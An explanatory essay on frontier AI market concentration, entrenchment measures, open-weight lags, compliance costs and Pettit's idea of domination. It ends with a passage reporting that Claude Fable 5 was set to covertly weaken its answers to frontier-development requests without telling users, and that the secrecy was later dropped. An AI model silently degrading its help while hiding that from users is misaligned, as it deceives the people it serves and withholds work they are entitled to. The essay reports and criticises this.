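# Entrenchment of Leading AI Companies as a Harm in Itself

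## What entrenchment means and how it could be a harm

In September 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began to argue publicly for slowing down, and a dispute followed over whether a slowdown led by the largest companies would also protect them from rivals. The public push began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that safety work needs time to keep up with the models' abilities. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei also wanted a narrow waiver from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could discuss safety together. Hanley and Rao (2026)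 called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that other critics warned a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as many others were trying to catch up.

Some of the doubters accept that the leaders mean what they say. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that concern about safety motivates the proposal, but adds that slower progress would relieve several business problems that fast-improving models have created for the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive,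 Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing but insisted that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Motive matters less here than effect, because a rule can keep rivals out just as well when its sponsors support it in good faith.

### How a costly rule could protect the leaders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The four companies at the centre of the dispute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. An incumbent is a company already building frontier AI, and an entrant is a company or group trying to reach the frontier for the first time. Entrants sometimes succeed. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

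The worry about entrenchment extends beyond the pacing proposals to any rule that makes AI development more expensive, such as a tax, liability rule, licence or testing duty. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that only wealthy companies could afford mandatory independent testing, though the requirement may sound logical.

Suppose that training a model costs a fixed sum F and answering each query costs c. A company that answers q queries then has an average cost per query of F/q + c. A testing duty with a fixed price R adds R/q to that average, so the burden per query shrinks as the company grows. Suppose, for illustration, that R is $50 million. An incumbent that answers 100 billion queries pays an extra 0.05 cents on each. An entrant that answers one billion pays an extra 5 cents on each, a hundred times as much, and probably has to find the $50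 million before it has sold anything.

Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on how it works. A fixed tax per query adds the same amount to every company's average cost, while a duty that applies only above a size threshold can favour entrants. Amodei made the second point in reply to critics of Anthropic's approach to regulation, as reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, August 2026). He says Anthropic tries to back rules that slow the frontier companies and leave smaller competitors alone, such as California's SB 53, which has a revenue threshold of $500 million. This is a fair answer to the claim that all safety rules protect incumbents, but it is incomplete, because a successful entrant must eventually cross the threshold and may do so while its rivals have many times its revenue.

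### Concentration, entrenchment and contestability

Concentration is how much of a market or resource a few firms hold at one moment. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has a share of 100, so the index for a monopoly is 100² = 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so the leader in the four-firm market holds 40 per cent of sales but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the four-firm market. Under the merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market with an index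 above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The index measures market shares at one moment, so it doesn't show who held them five years earlier or who could take them next year. Entrenchment is concentration that lasts because rivals cannot displace the leaders, even when they offer a better product. Contestability is how easily a newcomer can enter a market and take business from its leaders, and a concentrated market becomes entrenched when contestability is low.

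Two imaginary markets show how little the index reveals about this. Letters stand for firms.

| Market share | Open market, year 1 | Open market, year 6 | Closed market, year 1 | Closed market, year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | E | A | A |
| 30% | B | C | B | B |
| 20% | C | F | C | C |
| 10% | D | A | D | D |
| HHI | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In the open market, customers can switch supplier in an afternoon and a newcomer can rent the equipment it needs. Two newcomers, E and F, have entered, B and D have left, and A has fallen from first place to last. In the closed market, a licence takes years to get and customers cannot take their data with them, so better products from outside never reach them. The index is the same for both markets in each year.

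Turnover is a better sign than the index, but it can also mislead. The closed market's leaders would look the same from outside if they had stayed on top for six years by making the best product. Entrenchment is defined by what would happen if a rival had something better, and nobody can observe that directly while the leaders are also the best. Evidence has to come from the barriers, such as the cost of entry or how hard it is for customers to leave. Doctorow (2026) refers to such barriers in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* when he sums up the suspicion about a slowdown: "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition."

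Contestability can discipline even a monopoly. In the limiting case, which the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig worked out in the early 1980s, entry is free and a firm that leaves can recover what it spent, so even a monopolist has to price as though it had competitors. Frontier AI is far from that case, because a company can't recover the cost of training a model that finds no buyers.

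There are good reasons to expect frontier AI to stay concentrated even without new rules. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra find a strong tendency towards concentration among the most advanced general-purpose models. Training is expensive and use is cheap, so average cost falls with scale. It also costs less for one company to make several models than for several companies to make one each. Being early brings advantages too, although the leaders have to keep spending to hold them. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market may settle at one producer or a few. Their first recommendation is therefore that regulators keep the market contestable, for instance by stopping incumbents from using predatory pricing or strategic lobbying to deter newcomers. They treat entrenchment as partly preventable even if regulators have to accept concentration.

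Any such measurement also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a count of models is too narrow, because several competing models may rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. The concentration index can be low for models even when it is very high for chips. An entrant might then outperform every rival model and still depend on a supplier that also serves, or owns a stake in, its competitors.

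### Three readings of "a harm in itself"

People who call entrenchment "a harm in itself" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

Calling entrenchment a harm in itself may mean that it does harm apart from its effects on prices and quality. Antitrust cases usually concern higher prices, worse products or restricted supply. For example, a lawsuit claims that four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if subscriptions stay cheap and the models keep getting better, other harms are possible. Korinek and Vipra write that the same flaw could spread through the whole economy if everyone relies on one model or a few, and that regulatory capture could grow, meaning that regulation comes to serve the regulated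 firms instead of the public. Marciniak adds that a company whose services people need can set rules for them through its contracts and technical choices, even when its AI gives accurate answers. In his analysis, size alone is not a wrong, and the danger is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. Being unable to replace a provider easily is close to entrenchment as a single customer would experience it.

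Or they may mean that entrenchment is a harm whatever caused it. A rule that raises costs is only one possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with how much power is concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway era could let dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals, with no safety rule involved. If lasting dominance makes independent scrutiny harder, it does so just as much whether the dominance came from a crash, a licensing law or fair competition.

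This reading broadens the harm but makes it harder to attribute to any particular rule. A testing duty is responsible only for the entrenchment it adds to what would have happened anyway. If the leaders would have held their position for ten years without the duty and will hold it for twelve with it, the harm from the duty is the two extra years. Critics of safety rules often skip this comparison and blame the rule for all of the industry's concentration. Defenders can make the opposite mistake by saying that the market was going to concentrate regardless, which overlooks the concern that a rule could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

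Entrenchment could also be a harm even if the company never misuses its power. Suppose an entrenched company treats everyone well for fifty years. Many people would say that nothing bad has happened. Others would say that something was wrong throughout, because everyone depended on the company's continued goodwill, a condition philosophers call domination. This objection is easily confused with the worry that the company might later behave badly, but that worry is a forecast, which evidence about companies and their incentives can make more or less plausible. The claim about domination is meant to hold even if good behaviour were guaranteed, so it has to be settled by philosophical argument rather than by evidence about behaviour.

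Strictly speaking, only this last reading makes entrenchment bad in itself. The other two treat it as a cause of harms that ordinary competition analysis tends to miss. Those two readings cover all the mechanisms examined here, so a reader who rejects the philosophical argument can still accept every mechanism.

### The proposed mechanisms, and the claim on the other side

Writers who worry about entrenchment usually propose four mechanisms:

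- Concentrated power: if a few companies control the most capable AI, then those companies, or anyone who gains control of them, could more easily seize political or economic power that nobody can take back.
- Fewer checks: with fewer developers there are fewer rivals, outside researchers and alternative employers able to test a company's safety claims or expose its mistakes.
- Lost safety innovation: an entrant that the barriers keep out might have brought a safer way to build or control AI, and the incumbents have less reason to look for one if nobody can take their customers.
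- Dependent regulators: a government that relies on a few companies for expertise, information and the AI systems it uses may be unable to overrule them.

These mechanisms need different evidence, and one can occur without the others. A country could have an excellent independent regulator and still face a company powerful enough to ignore it. A new entrant could also weaken the incumbents' hold without bringing any safety ideas.

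The counterargument to all four is that fewer developers are easier to keep safe. In August 2026, Axios described the wider dispute as one over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. One argument for containment is that each developer may cut its safety effort for fear of falling behind, which produces a race to the bottom. Korinek and Vipra, though concerned about market power, accept that concentration may let producers take better account of accidents and misuse, since competitive pressure could push them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that frontier companies could avoid such a race by working together, but that fear of antitrust action discourages them. Each additional developer is also another organisation that has to make good choices. In *We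 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei stresses how much depends on the way each developer builds, tests and, if necessary, holds back its models when a sizable number of actors can make powerful AI.

Most of this is an argument for having few developers, but it does not obviously require that they always be the same few. A regulator can inspect four companies this year and a slightly different four in five years. If ease of supervision were the only concern, a market could be concentrated enough to supervise and contestable enough to avoid entrenchment. But contestability works by making leaders afraid of losing their place, and that same fear drives the race to the bottom. The two sides disagree mainly about how far a rule can preserve the threat of replacement without also rewarding haste.

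## How lasting the leading firms' position is

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the developers of the four highest-rated language models in November 2024. The same four companies are at the centre of the 2026 pacing dispute, though xAI is now called SpaceXAI. The list was quite different in February 2024. Korinek and Vipra's earlier draft, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, ranked Mistral third on a common test of knowledge, Inflection fourth and Anthropic sixth, and did not include xAI. Microsoft then hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and xAI reached the top three 17 months after it was founded.

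Newcomers could break into the leading group in 2024. Since then the leaders have kept overtaking one another, but the group's membership has hardly changed. Stability alone does not prove entrenchment, so the barriers to joining the group matter more.

### What could lock the frontier

Korinek and Vipra argue that the market tends towards concentration, starting with the cost of training. Developers increased the computing power behind leading models about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Chips became cheaper meanwhile, so spending grew more slowly, at about 3.1-fold a year. The earlier draft of their paper predicts that this will lead to a two-tier market, in which a few well-funded companies at the top have some market power and the less capable models below face strong competition.

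Whether rising costs force companies out depends on how fast sales grow. Suppose that customers together pay M more each year than it costs to run the models for them, and that each frontier company must spend F a year on training. At most M/F companies can then cover their costs. If M is $8 billion and F is $1 billion, the limit is eight companies. If M then doubles every year while F triples, the limit falls to five after one year, three after two and two after three. Price competition would reduce M and force companies out sooner.

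Chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one company supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that those chips need. A dominant supplier does not entrench any particular developer if it treats them all alike, but many suppliers favour particular developers. Google designs its own AI chips, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. In October 2024 OpenAI also insisted that its new investors not invest in rival companies, according to Korinek and Vipra.

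Money spent on chips also attracts researchers, who prefer to work where they can train the best models. These scarce researchers keep a company ahead, but they may also leave to start a rival, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

User data could entrench the leading firms if more users meant more data, more data meant a better model, and a better model attracted still more users. Large technology companies also hold emails, videos and search records that nobody else can train on. Latecomers are also shut out of sites that earlier developers could read freely, because publishers have since closed them. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

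Money can overcome most of the barriers that protect the leading firms. Korinek and Vipra concluded from xAI's rise that the frontier was contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". But no amount of money might be enough to overcome a head start in using AI to automate research. A better model would help its owner build the next one sooner, so a small lead could grow. A footnote in the 2024 draft warns that a model able to improve itself without human input could make early advantages snowball into a large monopoly.

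The tendency towards concentration is still a forecast, and in the first year after it was made the market became more competitive. When the two economists circulated the first version of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

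### The case that followers will keep the market open

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the market is competitive and will probably stay so. It replies mainly to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want governments to consider regulating AI companies somewhat like utilities.

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two, so that C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ + Q₂ = Q. If training a model costs F and each query costs c, one company spends F + cQ to answer Q queries, while two companies spend 2F + cQ between them. By this simple formula, AI is always a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib object that factories and data centres reach capacity, and that F is small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to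 run it, against more than $10 billion in revenue, so a second company that repeated the training would raise total costs by about 17 per cent. Customers might well accept that increase in exchange for a choice of products, especially since some prefer one model for code and another for writing.

This is a good reply to the fear that one company will take the whole market, but a weaker argument against a group of four keeping their lead.

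Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that fast followers can match the leaders a few months later at much lower cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that stops a little short of the frontier avoids most of the expense. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained a much better model for just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research behind its method, but Goldstein and Salib point out that the GPT-4 figure also excludes research and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

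They also doubt that user data still matters much. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers build virtual environments where a program can check the answers, so progress depends on good problems and good checking. A company can do this without customers, but it needs engineers and a great deal of computing power, so the barrier to entry may have changed more than it has shrunk. User data could also become important again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain an edge by training continually on user feedback.

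Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that companies innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from what they invent. In AI, the leaders would earn high profits for a few months, until competition from followers eroded them. This argument defends only temporary market power, so it depends on followers continuing to catch up. If a rule held them back, the leaders could keep earning those profits without innovating further.

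### What the 2026 concentration figures count

Akimitsu's figures for 2026 seem to support opposing views because one measures concentration among developers and the other among countries. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is about 490 for AI developers, far below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, but 5,539 when the same kind of models are grouped by country.

| Index | Whose shares | Shares of what | Number of equals with the same index |
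|---|---|---|---|
| 490 (2025) | Developers | Frontier models released that year | 20 |
| 1,150 (July 2026) | Model providers | Usage on OpenRouter | 9 |
| 1,410 (2025) | Cloud companies | Revenue from cloud infrastructure | 7 |
| 2,977 (2023) to 5,539 (part of 2026) | Countries | Frontier models released | 3.4 to 1.8 |

The figure of 490 is calculated by counting models, so a release that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users. It is also based on a broad definition of the frontier. The 2025 sample has 164 models, almost one every two days, and most of them cannot have been among the most capable in the world when they were released. The index shows that many organisations can make advanced models, but it is little guide to how many can lead.

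Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Usage is a better measure than a count of releases, but OpenRouter's users have already made it easy for themselves to switch, and most ChatGPT users never use the service. The figure probably reflects the choices of price-conscious programmers more than those of the whole market.

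Three companies hold 63 per cent of cloud revenue. Akimitsu treats this figure as a stand-in for computing capacity, which would be more useful to know. But the figure combines AI with ordinary web hosting and leaves out computers that a company keeps for its own use.

Grouping by country always pushes the index up, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. Ten American companies competing fiercely would count as one participant. The end point of the reported rise is also shaky, because the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 would produce exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the largest group to the second would cut the index to about 5,200. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040. The rise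 since 2023 is real, but it concerns the position of two countries, not of any company.

None of these indices measures what customers spend on AI models. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2023 OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent, which puts a spending index at 2,470 or more. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and if the two count as one supplier the index is at least 4,810. These shares are too old to describe the market today, but they show that a spending index can be several times as high as one based on a count of developers.

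Recent figures on entry and turnover suggest competition. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (OECD, 2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over about three years, the number of developers on its "economic frontier", which consists of the best model at each price, rose from 2 to 8, and most stays there last only a few months. But a cheap model can be on this frontier without coming near the most capable one. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because spending is so uneven. The five largest US technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026.

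### How far behind the followers are

The lag of open-weight models is a more direct test of Goldstein and Salib's argument. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

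Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for hacking and computer defence. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. These estimates range from three to ten months, with the shorter figures coming from the tests that are easiest to prepare for.

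Rivals catch up fast enough to limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities, but this isn't evidence that any of them can replace the leaders. A company that always trails by four months will keep pushing prices down without ever having the best model. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A permanent runner-up is only a partial check on harms unrelated to price, such as the leaders deciding how the most capable systems behave.

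### If the leaders keep their best models to themselves

These lags all start when a leader releases its model publicly. Goldstein and Salib likewise discuss the market for models that companies sell. But a company can also keep its best model internal, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower matches it in October, the lag measured from release is three months, but the real lag is nine. The follower can also compete away profits only on what the leader sells. Rival products put no pressure on the leader's use of the model for its own research, and the leader might also use it to gain political influence.

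A fast follower could still reach a given level of capability more cheaply each year, because chips and training methods would go on improving. But it could not study the leader's best model or train on its answers, and it might not even know which abilities were within reach. Published research used to provide some of this information, but according to the 2024 draft, Google began holding back important details after ChatGPT appeared.

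The outcome then depends on how much internal models speed up research. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead and its private model makes its research 50 per cent faster for a year. It does 18 months' worth of work in 12, so a follower working at the old pace ends the year ten months' worth of work behind. If the follower instead gets equally useful research tools four months after the leader does, it stays about four months behind.

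The gap in ability between open and closed models can widen even if open models stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that the length closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubled every three months instead, the same delay would make their tasks about 2.8 times as long.

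Good evidence suggests that competitors quickly match models on sale, but whether they can do the same for models kept internal is largely untested. Public data cannot answer this, because the companies that know how far ahead their internal models are have little reason to disclose it. The case for an open market is weakest where AI most speeds up its owner's research.

### How a costly rule adds to entrenchment

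A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. If the rule drives out enough competition, the price rises, and the remaining company gains when the price rises by more than its average cost.

A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size, would equal 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Revenue is not always the right comparison, because a company trying to reach the frontier relies on investors' money and may have almost no revenue. It also helps to compare the cost with what the company must spend on training. The table does this for three imaginary developers. Its last column replaces the fixed cost with a charge of 1 per cent of training spending,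 a simple example of a cost that scales with computing power.

| Developer | Revenue | Training budget | $20 million as share of revenue | $20 million as share of training budget | 1% charge as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $10 billion | $2 billion | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Small follower | $50 million | $10 million | 40% | 200% | 0.2% |
| Well-funded challenger | $50 million | $2 billion | 40% | 1% | 40% |

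The fixed cost of $20 million adds little to the $2 billion that the well-funded challenger has to raise anyway, but it triples what the small follower must spend. If the charge scaled with training instead, the follower would pay only $100,000, and the challenger would still pay $20 million.

A developer will enter the market if pV > K + R, where p is its chance of success, K is the cost of training, R is the cost of complying with the rule, and V is the profit it would make if it succeeded, before subtracting K and R. Suppose a small developer has a one-in-four chance of making $80 million, training costs $10 million, and compliance costs $20 million. Its expected gain of $20 million justifies the training cost alone but not the total of $30 million, so it stays out. An incumbent has already paid for its current model, so it only has to decide whether staying in business is worth another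 $20 million.

With fewer followers, the leader keeps its high profits for longer and can spend them on chips and researchers. That spending makes its next model more expensive to match and discourages the next entrant. A fixed cost that looks trivial beside a frontier training budget can therefore entrench the leader indirectly, by removing the low-cost followers on whom Goldstein and Salib's argument depends.

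Review time can matter as much as money. If every new model needs three months of review, the follower's lag does not change. But if a leader with experienced compliance staff gets through in one month and a newcomer needs four, a four-month lag becomes seven.

Scaling the cost with computing power does not fully solve the problem, because a newcomer that needs twice the computing power to make an equally good model will pay twice the charge. An efficient follower such as DeepSeek would do well under such a rule, but an inexperienced challenger might not. The closest open-weight follower in December 2026 was Chinese, so an American rule that covered only American developers would not affect it but would burden the domestic followers, which were already further behind. If the rule also stopped customers from using foreign models that had not passed the same tests, it could remove the leaders'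 strongest outside competition.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a useful test because it took effect for large and small companies on the same day. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic, before and after enforcement began on 25 May 2018.

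One week after enforcement began, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. Both overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

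The study is good evidence that a rule with no competition purpose can quickly favour large suppliers. It is not evidence about the fixed cost in the $20 million example, because much of the change came from customers. Websites shared responsibility for what their vendors did with personal data, and keeping a few well-known vendors may have looked safer. Something similar could happen in AI if hospitals or banks were liable for the mistakes of the models they used. They might drop a small supplier that had passed every test because choosing a famous one would be easier to defend in court.

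The sizes of these effects can't be applied to frontier AI companies, because website vendors were numerous and most cost far less to start. The study also measured concentration by how many sites used each vendor, not by revenue, so it has some of the same limits as a count of AI models. The effect faded, which shows that a jump in concentration need not become entrenchment. But the small vendors still existed when websites wanted them back, and a website could add one again with little more than a few lines of code. An AI developer that cancels a training run, gives up its chips and loses its researchers would find it much harder to return.

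## Unchecked discretion as a harm even when it is used well

If a few companies keep their lead for years, they also keep the power to decide who may use the most capable AI and on what terms. Philosophers in the republican tradition (named after the Roman republic, not the American party) object to the power itself, while most critics worry that the companies will decide badly. The Romans thought that a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because the kindness could end whenever the master chose. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) restates the modern version of this idea, which he has defended since the 1990s.

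### The argument in steps

Pettit defines interference in another's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. On his account, an agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. His example is an employer who could fire workers for speaking out at election time but doesn't, so the workers say what they like only because the employer permits it.

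He treats such power as a serious wrong only when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in a particular society, such as communicating, moving home or making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The power to impose trivial penalties does not count, and social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful as effectively as a law.

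For a company that controls access to frontier AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will.
2. An agent that never uses this power still has it.
3. Good behaviour therefore does not end domination.
4. Domination is a serious wrong when it reaches a person's basic liberties.
5. A frontier AI company can withdraw, weaken or misrepresent what its models will do for a user, more or less at will.
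6. Some people need frontier AI to exercise their basic liberties.
7. Those people therefore suffer a serious wrong, even if the company treats them well.

The conclusion does not imply that the company's executives did anything wrong. Pettit thinks the complaint may properly be directed at the state, which could have changed the law and did not.

The first four steps are Pettit's. He says such power can arise between corporations and consumers, but his paper is not about AI. The sixth step is the weakest. Pettit accepts that the basic liberties change with technology, but someone who plans holidays with a chatbot loses little by using last year's model. The step is more plausible for people whose profession depends on the best tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such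 as cybersecurity and life sciences. A hospital's security team that Anthropic has not vetted must use something else.

Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, had made a related argument about industry. In a 1911 essay he wrote that people who depend on others financially can be free only if they have a right to that support, rather than receiving it as a favour. Four years later he told a federal commission that a giant corporation might be benevolent but was still an absolutism. He feared that such a corporation could become a state within the state, and that people with no say in their working lives would be badly prepared to govern themselves.

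Brandeis's concern for self-government adds a harm to the whole public, including people who never deal with the company. His argument is partly a prediction about how citizens and institutions will behave, so, unlike Pettit's, it needs evidence. Marciniak describes a possible modern case in which a provider can use its terms of service to define what research it permits, and universities that rely on a few providers may drift towards topics that suit those providers' platforms.

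### Anthropic's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic disclosed a restriction on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a large model. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the original wording on his blog, Anthropic openly switched users to a weaker model for risky requests about biology or hacking. Users who asked for help with frontier development would stay on Fable 5 and receive less effective answers without being told.

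The company could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's safety concern and its commercial interest both favoured the restriction, so outsiders had no good way to tell how much each had mattered.

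Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and thought the policy showed Anthropic was "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. His objection is especially relevant to entrenchment because building a rival is one way to stop depending on a company.

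Anthropic soon gave way. In a statement that Willison (2026) also reproduced, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June it had revised the system card. The app would now tell users when it passed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programmers who connected to Fable 5 directly would get a refusal with a reason.

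Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new system, so the more honest policy may have blocked more people it was not meant to target.

The hidden version clearly fits Pettit's definition of interference, since Anthropic would have misrepresented what the user was getting. The visible version is a harder case. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, doubts that a driver who refuses someone a lift, even out of prejudice, interferes with that person's choice. A company that openly declines to help build a rival's model might likewise be withholding a favour. Much depends on what the user could reasonably expect. Unlike a business that never had a function, one that has organised its work around a model is made worse off when the function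 is removed.

Public pressure restrained Anthropic, and Pettit allows that such pressure can count as protection. But it worked here because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Without that disclosure, users would have struggled to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. They still have to trust the company to keep its safeguards visible.

The same discretion can also work in users' favour. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. People who wanted help with laboratory results got better service. Anthropic had chosen to restrict them and then, as a kind master might, chose to restrict them less.

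### Whose decision it was

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, criticizes the policy on grounds that apply whether or not it was a bad one. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he writes. He accepts that advanced AI is dangerous and that many leaders of frontier companies are thoughtful people, but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". His argument is close to Pettit's, although Konwinski appeals to democracy and open science instead of Roman liberty.

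Taken literally, his claim is too strong. Companies routinely decide what their products will do, and few people think a company must help its competitors. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its models for frontier development. It also points out that without the new safeguards users would have had only Opus, so even an overcautious Fable 5 left them better off. A republican can accept all of this and still object to Anthropic's discretion, because a kind master's servant may live better than a free person with no money and still be subject to the master's will.

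Konwinski is more persuasive if he means that Anthropic was acting as a regulator. It was judging which other developers were safe enough to help, which is a public question, and it answered to nobody outside the company. A small software company that banned the same uses would be making an ordinary business decision, since the people it turned away could easily go elsewhere.

### Whether a choice among companies ends domination

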